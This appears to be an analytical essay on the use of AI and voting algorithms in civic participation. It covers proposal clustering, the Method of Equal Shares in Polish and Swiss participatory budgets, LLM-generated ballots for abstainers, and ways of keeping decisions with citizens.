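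Ferreira, Silva and colleagues (2025) have since tried to automate this kind of sorting in *Semantic Clustering of Civic Proposals*. They used the clustering program BERTopic to group 10,022 proposals from Brasil Participativo, including those for the federal plan. They let the program find its own groups in one version, and in another they gave extra weight to words from the government's official subject vocabulary, which has 26 main headings, such as housing, energy and national defence.

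The researchers had an LLM assign each proposal to an official heading, then measured how well the program's groups matched those headings. They used the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance. Using the official words raised the score from 0.21 to 0.31, a clear improvement but still low. The researchers removed proposals that fitted no group before calculating the score, so unusual proposals didn't count against the software.

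The way the researchers measured accuracy is more worrying than the score. Citizens had picked a category for each proposal on the website, so the researchers could have tested how often the software chose the same one. Instead, they treated the LLM's labels as the correct answers. A higher score therefore means that the software and the LLM more often put proposals under the same government heading. The researchers expect citizens to trust the process more when their proposals appear in the correct official categories, but didn't ask any citizens.

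The paper says that governments could add the software to participation platforms immediately, while keeping human checks for doubtful cases. Nothing in it suggests that the government has used the software to decide which ministry receives a proposal. If the government did so under the 2023 rules, software that follows an official vocabulary would take over a choice that citizens made themselves. That would be a technocratic shift even if the software made fewer mistakes than the citizens, some of whom clearly chose odd categories.

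### Could these tools help inexperienced residents?

One argument for the tools is that the present system already favours people who know how to write a proposal, such as the university-educated residents behind most of Warsaw's projects. Sousa and colleagues point out that cities usually have only a few facilitators for dozens or hundreds of participants, so many people write their proposals alone and some send in a single line. Officials may reject a request for "more security" because it gives no location or cost. A chatbot could ask for the missing details at any hour and in any language. Most residents would presumably rather have a chatbot improve their proposal than have an official reject it.

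Grouping similar proposals can also stop them from splitting the vote. Suppose two nurses in different cities had submitted the same idea to Brazil's health list, and one got 800 votes and the other 700. Both would have missed the top 20, but a joint proposal with 1,500 votes would have made it. Big organisations avoid this problem by telling all their members which proposal to support. People who don't know each other are unlikely to discover that they want the same thing by scrolling through thousands of proposals.

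*Citizen Participation and Machine Learning for a Better Democracy* (Arana-Catania, van Lier and colleagues, 2021) reports that people in Madrid submitted over 26,000 proposals and 125,000 comments through Consul. A proposal needed a certain number of supporters before the city would consider it, so one that nobody could find had no chance. The researchers added tools to Consul that sort proposals by subject, show similar ones together, summarise comments and help people with the same interests find each other. These tools mostly serve citizens, who can use the groups to look for allies and still keep their own proposals. If officials used the same software to delete duplicates, some citizens would lose theirs.

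In 2017 Scotland's government and councils agreed that communities would decide how to spend at least 1% of council budgets, or about £100 million. *A mixed-methods ethnographic approach to participatory budgeting in Scotland* (Davies, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to study all 32 councils as they introduced Consul, some with the language tools and some without. Comparing the two groups could show whether the tools changed the result, which hardly any of the other cases can show.

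The early evidence is encouraging but limited. In a controlled trial before the Scottish project, the tools helped participants find information and interact with each other. *Evaluating the application of NLP tools in mainstream participatory budgeting processes* (Davies and Arana-Catania, 2021) then reported initial results suggesting that the tools might ease the problems councils face when they expand participatory budgeting. However, the researchers were testing tools that members of their own team had developed, and these results do not show that inexperienced residents got more of their projects funded.

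Drafting help has even less evidence behind it, since nobody has tried it in São Paulo. It could also widen the gap it is meant to close. Sousa and colleagues warn that richer and better-educated residents might use AI more effectively and dominate the process. Use of Participe+ is already uneven, with about 92% of visits coming from computers, although people in the poorer outskirts mostly use phones. A chatbot on the website would therefore mainly help residents who already manage without one.

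Some Scottish councils were reluctant to open Consul's proposal and debate pages because their staff couldn't analyse so much text by hand. Davies and colleagues ask whether tools that encourage citizens to contribute more will simply move the overload from citizens to officials, who may then need software of their own. A city that gives everyone a drafting assistant could receive several times as many polished proposals with no more staff to read them, and officials would then be much more tempted to use a forecast of which ones will win.

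## Who decides how the votes in a participatory budget are counted?

Whether a project on the ballot wins can depend on how the city counts the votes. Most cities fund projects in order of votes received until the money runs out, a method so familiar that it hardly looks like a choice.

The rule for counting votes is an algorithm, although anyone can run it by hand, and somebody has to choose its settings. Radio Szczecin's *SBO 2026* (2025) reports that residents of Szczecin, in Poland, chose 26 of 114 projects for a budget of 20 million zloty. A project there needs at least 50 votes, and if the next project on the list costs more than the money left, the city skips to one that fits. A city that stopped instead of skipping would fund fewer projects. Toruń splits part of its budget into 13 local pools, and in 2025 the local votes left 317,615 zloty unspent. The city moved this money to its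 citywide pool and used it for two more projects.

Critics of the usual method object that it doesn't account for what each voter has already won. If 51 of 100 voters support the same five cycling projects, those projects can use up the whole budget and leave the other 49 with nothing. Serwis Naukowy UW, the University of Warsaw's science news service, gives a milder example from Warsaw's 2021 vote. Cycling projects got 46% of the money with the support of 39% of voters. A school running track that would have cost 3.2% of the money wasn't funded, although 4.5% of voters supported it.

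### How the Method of Equal Shares works

Dominik Peters, Piotr Skowron and other researchers designed the Method of Equal Shares to prevent this. Every voter gets the same amount of imaginary money, which can pay only for projects that the voter supported. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting: Data, Tools, and Analysis*, a team that includes Peters and Skowron, define the method in roughly these steps:

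1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. For each project, add up the money its supporters have left. Set the project aside if they can't cover its cost.
3. Share the cost of each remaining project among its supporters, and fund the project that gives them the most satisfaction for their money.
4. Subtract what they paid and repeat from step 2, until no project's supporters can afford it.

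In step 3, each supporter of a project pays

payment = min(money left, α × satisfaction)

The program finds the value of α at which the payments add up to the project's cost, so α is a price per unit of satisfaction. Supporters who can't afford their part pay whatever they have left, which raises the price for the others. The project with the lowest α wins the round.

A ballot doesn't show how much satisfaction a voter would get from a project, so somebody has to decide how to measure it. When people tick the projects they support, the two main options are to set satisfaction equal to the project's cost or to count every project as 1.

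### Ten voters, three results

Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100, so each has 10 to spend.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Each would pay | Price (α) if satisfaction equals cost | Price (α) if every project counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | Voters 1–6 | 10 | 0.17 | 10 |
| B | 40 | Voters 1–5 | 8 | 0.20 | 8 |
| C | 30 | Voters 7–10 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 7.5 |

The usual method funds A, which has six votes, and B, which has five. That uses up the budget, and voters 7 to 10 get nothing.

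If satisfaction equals cost, Equal Shares also starts with A, because A has the lowest price. Voters 1 to 6 pay 10 each and have nothing left. They include all of B's supporters, so no one is left to pay for B. C's four supporters still have 40 between them and pay 7.5 each, so A and C win.

If every project counts as 1, C has the lowest price and wins the first round. B wins the second, and its supporters pay 8 each. Voters 1 to 5 now have 2 each and voter 6 still has 10. A's supporters therefore have 20 in total, but A costs 60, so it isn't funded and voter 6 gets nothing.

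The ballots are identical in all three cases, so an official who disliked A could keep it out by changing how the program measures satisfaction, even though A has the most votes. This would be much harder to do on purpose if the city had to choose this measure before anyone voted.

Satisfaction can be measured by a project's cost or by counting every project as 1, and neither way is obviously right. On one Polish ballot, nesting boxes for swifts cost 600 zloty and an educational path cost 100,000. The path is worth 167 times as much to its supporters as the boxes are to theirs if satisfaction equals cost, but the same if every project counts as 1.

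The usual method involves the same choice, though few people notice it. Ranking projects by votes amounts to measuring satisfaction by cost. A city that counted every project as 1 would rank them by votes per zloty, and in the ten-voter example it would fund C and B. Faliszewski and colleagues suggest that a city's use of the usual method could be a "revealed preference" for measuring satisfaction by cost, but it seems more likely that most cities have never considered the alternative.

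### What happens to the leftover money?

In the example, Equal Shares leaves 10 or 30 unspent, too little for the remaining project. In real votes the leftovers are much larger. Faliszewski and colleagues recounted votes from seven Polish cities and found that Equal Shares spent on average 50% of the money when each district had its own vote, and 32% when all of a city's projects competed together.

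A city therefore needs another rule for the rest, and they compared three:

- Spend what is left by the usual method.
- Assume that every voter gets a tiny amount of satisfaction from every project, so that their spare money can go to projects they didn't vote for.
- Give every voter one more zloty and start again from the beginning. Repeat this until no other project fits the budget, or until one more zloty would break it.

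They recommend giving out extra zloty, then using the usual method if money remains. In their tests, this shared influence more equally and left fewer voters with nothing. Going straight to the usual method gave slightly higher average satisfaction. The choice between these rules is therefore partly a political choice between equality and total satisfaction, and it can affect more than half of the budget.

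### Wieliczka: what the designers' evaluation shows

In April 2023, Wieliczka, in southern Poland, became the first municipality to use Equal Shares. It used the method for its "Green Million", a fund of 1 million zloty (about €220,000) for environmental projects. The ballot listed 64 projects, and 6,586 people voted, each for as many projects as they liked.

The evaluation comes from the researchers who promote the method, including Peters and Skowron. Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, called the results "very positive". They also published the votes and costs of every project, which allows other people to check the comparison and add to it:

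| | Equal Shares | Usual method, same ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 30 | 23 |
| Voters who got none of their projects | 18% | 28% |
| Funded projects per voter, among those they chose | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Money spent on projects a voter chose, on average | about 64,000 zloty | about 70,000 zloty |
| Longest distance to a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

(The 23 projects come from applying the usual method to the published votes. The average amounts come from multiplying each winner's votes by its cost and dividing the total by the number of voters.)

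The two methods select the same 19 projects, which account for about three-quarters of the money. With the rest, Equal Shares funded 11 mostly cheap projects, while the usual method would have funded four costlier ones and left the south of the municipality without any.

Flis and colleagues present the rise from 1.47 to 1.61 projects as a 10% improvement in satisfaction. But Wieliczka's program measured satisfaction by cost when it chose the winners, and by that measure the average voter did about 9% worse than under the usual method. The fall in the share of voters who got nothing, which represents roughly 650 people, is stronger evidence for Equal Shares because it doesn't depend on how anyone measures satisfaction.

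The comparison assumes that people would have proposed the same projects and voted the same way under either method. They might not have, since a rule that helps cheap projects may encourage people to propose them.

Some results look odd. An educational path in the village of Pawlikowice got 496 votes, the seventh-highest total, and lost, while a small green space with 101 votes won. The green space cost 8,300 zloty and the path 100,000. Many of the path's supporters had also voted for more popular projects, and after paying for those they had only about 93,900 zloty left. Flis and colleagues explain this clearly on the results page, but they didn't survey voters, so it isn't known whether the path's supporters found it convincing.

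### Aarau: what voters thought

The Swiss city of Aarau did survey people. In June 2023 it held an online vote on how to spend CHF 50,000, as part of a research project with three universities. Each voter distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects. *Stadtidee*, the city's final report (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025), puts turnout at about 1,700 people, against a target of 5,000. About a fifth of the voters lived outside Aarau.

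*Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Equal Shares funded 17 projects, where the usual method would have funded seven. The winners came from every district, according to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, a page on Peters and Skowron's website. The usual method would have funded only citywide projects and projects in the central district. Toruń's local pools also spread the money, but officials then have to set each district's boundaries and budget.

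In Aarau, none of the eight projects that cost CHF 15,000 or more won, while 17 of the 25 cheaper ones did. The losers included "Wild bees' paradise", which would have taken 40% of the budget. The researchers also asked 73 voters to compare randomly chosen pairs of projects. The project with the most points in the real vote also did best in these comparisons, but two losing projects, a CHF 15,000 cultural festival and a CHF 25,000 water playground, came close behind it. This is weak evidence, because each person saw only some of the pairs, but it suggests that people liked some expensive projects more than the list of winners implies.

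Equal Shares may also reward people who underestimate their costs, since a cheaper project needs fewer supporters. By December 2024, Aarau had completed nine of the 17 winning projects, extended the deadline for five and abandoned three. Two of those three were abandoned partly because of money: a hedge with a budget of CHF 1,000 and public bicycle pumps with a budget of CHF 4,000. Two small projects don't prove that the rule encourages low estimates, but officials who use it should probably check costs more carefully.

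The universities surveyed people before and after the vote. Pournaras and colleagues, who helped design the process, report that people had no clear preference between the two methods beforehand. The survey described the choices as "most votes", "most of the budget" and "satisfy most voters". People did not clearly favour the last of these, presumably Equal Shares, even though it sounds the most attractive.

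After the vote, people preferred Equal Shares to the usual method and thought it fairer. Seeing the winners under each method was enough to produce this preference, and adding an explanation of how the methods worked made no significant difference. People who preferred the usual method still found Equal Shares complex after the explanation. The second survey offered two versions of Equal Shares and one of the usual method, which may have helped Equal Shares a little.

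Most people therefore seem to have judged the method by its results, as they reasonably do with many things they can't inspect, such as bridges. But this doesn't show that they could have spotted or challenged a mistake in the count.

Support for using Equal Shares again averaged 6.49 on a scale up to 10, which is favourable but not enthusiastic. Odermatt and colleagues want the city to keep the method's advantages, but admit that it was not easy to explain or understand. They recommend making sure that voters and the people who propose projects can follow it next time.

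### Where the method has spread

Świecie and the county of Pruszków in Poland, Winterthur in Switzerland and Assen in the Netherlands have since used Equal Shares. In April 2025, Serwis Naukowy UW reported that Pruszków's city council had adopted it for the city's whole participatory budget of about 2.2 million zloty, a first for Poland.

The same article, from the university where Skowron works, says there are practically no arguments against the method, which it describes as resistant to manipulation and free of extra costs. Aarau's officials would probably dispute the claim about costs. The city spent CHF 27,551 on communication, almost as much as the CHF 29,262 it had paid out for projects by the end of 2024. The communication spending covered publicity for the whole process, including the call for ideas, but Odermatt and colleagues also mention that an unfamiliar process required extra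 explanation.

### Is a complicated rule technocratic?

The computer scientist Niclas Boehmer is a more useful critic because he likes the method. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Algorithmic Governance* (2024), he considers Equal Shares provably fairer than the usual method, but points out that its results are extremely hard to calculate by hand in a real vote. A losing project might also win if one of its supporters stays at home, so it's hard for people to know how best to vote. More generally, he warns that the designers of such systems have a lot of influence over how the systems work, which could lead to "an unchecked rule by experts".

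Residents don't normally choose how votes are counted, so a city that adopts Equal Shares isn't taking that choice away from them. They do lose the ability to recount the votes themselves, and some of their ability to argue about the result. In return, fewer of them end up with none of the projects they voted for. It also matters who adopts the rule. In Pruszków, elected councillors did, and residents can vote them out. In Aarau, the method was introduced as part of a research project, and the people who knew most about it were also studying its success.

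Boehmer's solution is to publish each result with a simple explanation that works as a "verification code". People could then check the result without understanding the algorithm. For Equal Shares, the explanation would list how much imaginary money each voter paid towards each project. Anyone could check that:

- every voter started with the same amount and paid only for projects they supported
- every winning project received its full cost
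- no losing project's supporters had enough money left to pay for it.

In the ten-voter example, funding A and C passes this test because voters 1 to 6 pay for A, voters 7 to 10 pay for C, and B's supporters have nothing left. Funding A and B fails because every voter would need at least 16.7 for A's and B's supporters to cover both projects, and with that much, C's supporters could easily have paid for C.

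But C and B also pass the test, because A's supporters have 20 left and would need 60. A resident could confirm that the official list of winners was valid without learning that a different setting would have given an equally valid list with A on it. Being able to check the result doesn't give residents a say in choosing the rule. The test is also based on the idea that everyone should control an equal part of the budget. Someone who thinks the project with the most votes should always win would disagree with the test itself, and checking the result wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

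Wieliczka published something close to what Boehmer wants. A technical report, *Wieliczka Zielony Milion 2023* (2023), lists how much money each project's supporters had in each round. The municipality began with about 152 zloty per voter, and according to a footnote, a computer program raised this to 312.84 to spend as much of the budget as possible. Together, the voters then had about 2.06 million zloty of imaginary money for a budget of 1 million, which works only because many of them can't spend all of theirs.

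In this report's first-round table, the 720 supporters of the most popular project together have 227,402 zloty, which is 315.84 each, not the 312.84 reported. The report doesn't explain the difference. It may be a harmless slip, and it doesn't show that the wrong projects won. Outsiders can find such problems only because the researchers published the tables, but they would need the individual ballots to find out whether this one matters.

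Boehmer also suggests telling people how close each project came to winning. Flis and colleagues did this for a project called "green lesson", whose supporters had 49,998 zloty towards its cost of 50,000. The program had stopped raising the voters' shares because one more zloty each would have broken the budget, presumably by funding this project. The municipality had only 4,921 zloty left. The explanation of how close the project came is accurate, but it could easily make its supporters think that it lost by 2 zloty and that one more vote would have been enough.

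### AI models that vote for absent people

In *Generative AI Voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) used data from Aarau's vote to test a more radical idea, having LLMs fill in ballots for people who don't vote. They gave the models people's survey answers, including their age, education, politics and favourite kinds of project, then compared the models' ballots with the ones these people had cast. They also tested the models on American presidential elections.

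| Vote | Options | Average match with a person's own ballot |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | 82.3% |
| Practice question in the Aarau survey | 5 | 27.2% |
| Real vote in Aarau | 33 | 5.2% |

(Majumdar and colleagues measured the match by comparing the options in pairs.)

The models could barely predict how a particular person in Aarau had voted. But when the researchers counted all the AI ballots together, the winners were much closer to the real ones. The match averaged 68.8% under Equal Shares and a similar proportional method, and was a good deal lower under the usual method.

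A model can get the vote totals right even when it gets individual votes wrong, because the mistakes can cancel out. Suppose two people vote for a playground and two for a bench. If the model assigns all four people the wrong vote, each option still gets two votes.

Equal Shares also makes a close match easier to achieve. Cheap projects need few supporters, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. When Majumdar and colleagues simulated a vote with 80% abstention, Equal Shares still selected 84% of the same projects without AI. They acknowledge that comparisons also favour Equal Shares because it funds more projects. When they adjusted for this, it still did better than the usual method, but by less.

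The "abstainers" in these experiments had all voted. The researchers took voters who had low trust in institutions, little political engagement or weak digital skills, and replaced their ballots with AI ones. With Equal Shares, this restored the original result better than replacing the ballots of randomly chosen voters, by up to 50% for the least engaged group. Actual non-voters may differ from these voters, and they are less likely to answer the long surveys that the models relied on. They also leave no ballots to compare with the AI's.

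The researchers used old models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 3), and a simpler machine-learning program did slightly better than any of them. Newer models may well predict individual votes more accurately. GPT-3.5 often changed its choices when the researchers changed the ballot format, for example from ticking projects to distributing points. Its choices were 72.1% consistent across formats, compared with 97.1% for people. A city that used such a model could change the vote predicted for an absent resident by redesigning the ballot.

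Even a perfect prediction of someone's vote wouldn't amount to their consent. A friend who knows exactly how you would vote still can't vote for you. People may stay away because they are busy, don't care which project wins, or think the whole process is a waste of money. Whatever their reason, an AI ballot would count them as supporting particular projects. Majumdar and colleagues accept that AI shouldn't vote for people who abstain deliberately, and intend it for those who want to take part but face barriers. You can't reliably tell these groups apart from survey scores for trust or digital skills, but you could by asking people. The researchers leave open who would choose the information the models use and whether citizens would keep control of them.

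An AI model would be closer to an assistant if people appointed it themselves, saw its ballot before it counted and could change it. Without those conditions, this would be the clearest technocratic shift, because residents would lose both their vote and their choice not to use it. In Aarau, where 1,700 people voted, reaching the target of 5,000 voters would have taken 3,300 AI ballots, almost two for every real one. Whoever wrote the model's instructions could have had more influence over the result than all the people who voted.

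## What would keep decisions with citizens, and at what cost?

A city can prevent AI models from voting for absent residents simply by not using them. Software that sorts comments or checks proposals is harder to give up, because somebody has to do that work when thousands of people write in. The main remedies therefore leave the software in place and try to give citizens some power over it. Several are still mostly ideas:

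| Remedy | What citizens could do | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing data, code and prompts | Check the results and produce a rival count | In use, usually incomplete |
| Letting participants correct a summary | Object before officials act on it | In use at meetings, untested in large written consultations |
| Sharing control of prompts | Help to write an LLM's instructions | One small pilot |
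| Community-run platforms | Influence which features the software has | In use since 2019 |
| Reasons for every rejection | Argue with a specific objection | In use in a few cities |

### Publishing the data, code and prompts

The main power that publication gives outsiders is the ability to make a rival count, as journalists did with Canada's raw answers. But incomplete publication can leave outsiders unable to check the results, as in France, where researchers couldn't reproduce the official percentages. To make checking possible, a government has to publish the code, labels, prompts and settings it used, along with any comments that models disagreed about. These files already exist, so the main work is removing personal details.

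Few residents will open such files, so some researchers build tools that let people trace a summary back to its sources. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes one called VoicesView, which covers comments residents made at council meetings in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Seattle. When someone types in an issue, VoicesView finds ten relevant comments and has an LLM summarise them. Every statement in the summary links to the comments behind it, and users can watch video of the speakers.

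Yan and colleagues tried VoicesView with 72 residents. The share who felt that local government heard their voice rose from 28% to 46% (from about 20 people to 33). The share who correctly answered a question about how council meetings work rose from 53% to 74%.

The gain in knowledge is useful, but it is less clearly good that people felt more heard, because using the tool gave them no new influence over either council. A government could find that effect attractive as a substitute for giving people influence.

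Links also can't show readers what a summary leaves out. VoicesView can search 1,292 comments from Seattle, but each summary covers only ten of them. For the four issues suggested on the home page, including housing, the researchers chose the comments themselves.

*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) describes software that selects arguments for people to read before they vote. The program scores each argument by adding three numbers: one for the argument itself, one for arguments that reinforce it and one for arguments that rebut it. Participants can look up all three numbers and see which arguments they would have received under different settings. According to the paper, a sum of three terms is about the limit of what people can check while deciding how to vote. This limit is a judgement based on earlier design research rather than a measurement, but an LLM is far too complex to check under any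 plausible limit. People can still notice that an LLM has put their comment under the wrong label without knowing how it chose that label.

### Letting participants correct the summary

Weinberg proposes in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026) that organisers return AI summaries to participants for correction before decision-makers see them. Weinberg imagines a healthcare consultation with 15,000 responses in three languages. Many Spanish speakers worry about care for undocumented residents, but the summary puts their concern under "access and affordability". The people who wrote those responses would probably catch this mistake, which officials might never notice.

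A Dutch start-up, Dembrane, already does something like this at meetings. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes how participants record their small-group discussions on their phones. The software transcribes the recordings and identifies themes while everyone is still in the room, so people can challenge its interpretation. The company claims almost 3,000 projects in two years, with clients including Amsterdam and Vienna. That shows demand for the product, but not how often participants corrected the analysis or whether their corrections affected a decision.

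A city can involve residents in interpreting data without using AI. *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) describes a 2022 case in Evanston, Illinois, where data showed that life expectancy in a mostly Black neighbourhood was 16 years below the city's average. Before publishing the figures, the city invited residents to examine them, add local knowledge and discuss the consequences. Gordon reports that residents were then generally willing to work with the city on the problem, instead of suspecting its motives.

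Residents seem to want this sort of access. In *Voice to Vision* (2025), planners and residents helped to design a feedback system. The planners valued tools that found connections across many comments, while the residents cared more about seeing themselves reflected in the process and observing the rigour behind decisions. In 21 interviews for *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, many residents were happy for AI to tag and group comments but wanted people to make the final decisions on analysis and wording. Review by officials would satisfy that wish, so these residents weren't necessarily asking for citizens to have the last word.

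None of the governments in these cases has let participants correct the summary of a large written consultation. Letting people correct how the software categorized their comments need not take much staff time. If 5,000 people each received a link showing the category their comment was given, and 5% of them objected, an official spending ten minutes on each objection would need about 42 hours.

The summary itself is more difficult because participants will disagree about it. One person may think a paragraph exaggerates the opposition to a cycle lane, while another thinks it understates that opposition. If officials settle every dispute, they keep most of their power over the wording. They could instead print unresolved objections beside the summary, which would make it longer but stop it from reporting a consensus that participants reject.

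### Sharing control of the prompts

Citizens who can correct a summary still depend on instructions that somebody else wrote. Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, proposes that governments keep their prompts in a shared collection, which would record who wrote each prompt, what value it was meant to promote and every later change. The collection could operate under three sets of rules:

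- Open: any registered contributor can propose a prompt, and moderators remove only spam and unsafe material.
- Curated: a reviewer must approve each prompt, and the collection must cover a minimum range of groups and places.
- Veto: the curated rules apply, and designated community organisations can also block a prompt until a review with a time limit settles the matter.

Mushkani tested the idea with 443 prompts from community groups and urban practitioners in a large North American city, plus software-generated variations on them. An LLM judged 50 short descriptions of disputes over streets, using different prompts. It could favour cars, or favour walking, cycling, public transport and accessibility, or give a mixed answer. It gave mixed answers in 24% of cases with a prompt written by one author, and in 48% to 52% with prompts from the shared collection.

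This is good evidence that whoever writes the prompt can change the result, but it doesn't show that the shared prompts gave better answers. The "mixed" category included putting off the decision, which a neighbourhood that has argued about a junction for ten years may badly want to avoid.

Twelve people, two from each of six social groups, also rated how acceptable the answers were for their group on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.35 for the single author's prompt, 4.92 under the curated rules and 5.48 with the veto. However, the groups' ratings were further apart with the veto than under the curated rules, so some groups gained more from it than others. Mushkani also reports, using an invented list of incidents, that harmful outputs took 30.5 hours to fix under the open rules and 5.6 hours with the veto. He presents the pilot as an illustration and makes no claim about how real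 offices would perform.

Keeping decisions with citizens could take a lot of time and effort. For Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), 30 community organisations took part in a two-year process in Montréal to adapt an AI image generator to local views about public space. In 2,100 comparisons, residents then preferred the adapted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and had no preference in the other 1,100. Sorting comments is a different task from generating pictures of streets, and a city could write a prompt much faster than it could retrain a model. But getting 30 organisations to agree on the instructions would probably still take many meetings.

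A contributor to Decidim, a participation platform project, has proposed a more ambitious version, in which citizens would use the platform to write a "constitution" of principles for public AI models. The contributor didn't ask for this to become a main goal or receive major resources.

### Who controls Decidim?

Decidim is the best-known attempt to let a community run the software. Its code is open source, so anyone may inspect, copy and change it. According to Decidim, Barcelona began in 2016 with an adapted version of Madrid's Consul, then launched its own platform in 2017 after the two cities' teams disagreed about how to proceed. In 2019 the city handed maintenance of the code to a new non-profit, the Decidim Association. More than 450 cities and organisations have adopted the platform.

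In Barcelona City Council's *Decidim is becoming established as a digital standard for citizen participation*, a representative of the Decidim association says its founders wanted autonomy from the city government. The association's statutes give public administrations only an advisory role. In practice, Barcelona still has considerable influence. Decidim's *Technological Governance* explains that a team from the city council, the association and Localret, a consortium of Catalan local authorities, oversees the code and responds to users' requests for new features. The council's development contracts also help determine what programmers work on.

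The rules proposed in Decidim's *Internal regulation draft* resemble a participatory budget. The association's Technical Office suggests between three and ten strategic priorities, and anyone registered on the project's website can add more. Only members of the association can vote. The Technical Office then selects the priorities "based on the results", which doesn't clearly oblige it to follow the vote, a usual weakness of participatory budgets. Members would still have some real powers. If 10% of them support an item within 90 days, it goes on the governing committee's agenda, and the committee can't close more than half of its meetings in a year.

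These powers concern the software, not how a city uses it. A resident of a town using Decidim could join the association and vote for a better way to display rejected proposals, but the town's officials would still decide which proposals to reject. São Paulo's platform is also open source, and officials there decide which proposals are feasible. The number of cities using Decidim therefore doesn't show how much influence their residents have.

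Open code makes it easier for a city to change contractors without losing its platform, but somebody has to fund the shared work. Barcelona City Council has described an agreement with a scale of financial contributions for public bodies that join. If a few large cities pay for most of the development, they will probably get most of the features they want.

### Giving reasons for every rejection

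Publishing the reason for rejecting a proposal lets people dispute it. Open review in Spain gave participants this chance, and Warsaw publishes its evaluations of rejected projects. The best evidence that being able to dispute a rejection matters comes from São Paulo, where about 39 rejections would presumably have stood if the residents' councils had had no right to appeal.

Madrid required public explanations later in the process, after citizens had voted. According to *Online platforms of public participation* (2020), a proposal on the Decide Madrid website needed support from 1% of eligible residents, or 27,622 people, to advance to 45 days of debate and then a public vote. If it won, the council had one month to write reports on the proposal's legality, feasibility and cost, and had to publish them all.

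This order prevents experts from keeping a popular proposal off the ballot. But people may campaign for a year and win a vote before learning that their idea is illegal. Proposals that never reached 27,622 supporters received no report, though other citizens' lack of interest stopped them, not an official's judgement.

Giving reasons takes more staff time than publishing files. The departments near Madrid would have had to account for 819 missing proposals, which at 15 minutes each would take one person about 205 hours, or nearly six weeks. Grouping duplicates would reduce that. A town that spends millions on the winning projects can probably afford the staff, but at the same rate Brazil's federal government, with 8,254 proposals, would have needed more than a year of one person's time.

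An explanation for rejecting a proposal is worth publishing only if the reason comes from the person who made the decision, though software can tidy the wording. Officials may be tempted to have an LLM write the whole explanation, but it could produce a polite and plausible reason for any rejection, whether or not that was the official's actual reason.

### What did the OECD find in 50 cases?

The OECD collected the 50 cases in *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* through desk research and warns that the findings can't be generalised. Of these cases, 32 were pilots or one-off projects, mostly run by local governments.

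The documented results mainly concern speed, scale and the quality of discussion. Cambridge estimated how much time it saved. In an experiment in Madrid, AI tools reduced information overload, although the summaries of comments needed more work. In a British experiment with 5,734 participants, an AI facilitator from Google DeepMind made the discussion clearer and fairer and helped people reach consensus. More than 18,000 people in Finland gave their views through Polis, a platform that maps agreement and disagreement. These are real achievements, but they don't show that any government made a different decision as a result.

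The OECD gives the expected saving from Britain's Consult tool as 75,000 hours a year instead of 75,000 days. The figure in hours would value an official's time at about £267 an hour. The OECD also reports that Consult helped to reduce reviewers' bias, but the Scottish reviewers may have deferred to the tool.

Much of the rest is advice or prediction. The OECD warns that officials may trust AI too much, that cities may come to depend on one supplier, and that governments may be tempted to consult simulated citizens instead of real ones. It also warns against doing nothing, since an understaffed government might cancel a consultation that AI would have made feasible. That is plausible, but the OECD doesn't name a consultation cancelled for this reason.

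### Can AI help governments to listen to more people?

The case for using AI to listen to citizens starts with the limits of existing methods. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that a citizens' assembly typically has 50 to 200 members, while public hearings favour people with free time and confidence. AI can translate, help people express their views, and group thousands of contributions. Once a system exists, adding a participant costs little, and the cost of running AI models at a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

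The OECD reports that in Britain a consultation with 30,000 responses needs 25 analysts for three months, which few local councils could manage. Fort Collins, Colorado, which used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land, is a weaker example of the problem. Weinberg says this analysis would once have been impossible for a city government, but at five minutes each, one person could read 4,000 responses in less than ten weeks.

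Enríquez and colleagues say that parts of the technology work in carefully designed settings, but that reliable results across many deployments are still to come. They also discuss the criticism that algorithms create a new form of technocratic control. They answer that AI should help citizens speak and understand each other, and shouldn't reach conclusions for them. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't fully meet the criticism, because a program that only groups comments can still determine which concerns an official sees.

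Gordon has a more basic doubt. In nearly two decades of helping local governments involve the public, Gordon has found that they gather people's views but have little inclination to use them, because holding a meeting brings far more political benefit than analysing the results. This is one person's experience, but the public seems to share the suspicion. In the OECD's 2023 survey, only slightly more than one in three people thought their government would change a policy that most people opposed, a smaller share than in 2021.

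Which side is right depends on why a government isn't listening. If it receives hundreds of thousands of comments, as the American environmental agency did, better software could bring neglected arguments to officials' attention. A better summary would have made no difference in New Zealand, where the minister went ahead despite a clear count of the opposition. Gordon isn't against AI either, and thinks governments would be misguided not to use new technology. But before buying a tool to collect more opinions, a city could reasonably publish what it did with the last ones it collected.

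### Privacy, manipulation and unequal use

Publishing comments can expose the people who wrote them, which is why the French government kept the town-hall books offline. Removing names doesn't always help, since a comment about the only wheelchair user on a small street still identifies that person. Giving each person a private link to their own comment and its label avoids this problem, but then outsiders can't check the whole analysis. A government could give accredited researchers access to all the comments and labels, as long as officials can't choose only friendly researchers.

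Publishing the rules can also help people manipulate them. If a tool drops themes with fewer than ten comments, a campaigner who knows this can find ten people to write in. Open Source Politics, a French company that runs Decidim platforms, reports that the platforms already receive subtle AI-generated spam and that it is developing AI defences. Those defences could mistake a clumsy but genuine comment for spam, so people whose comments are blocked need a way to appeal.

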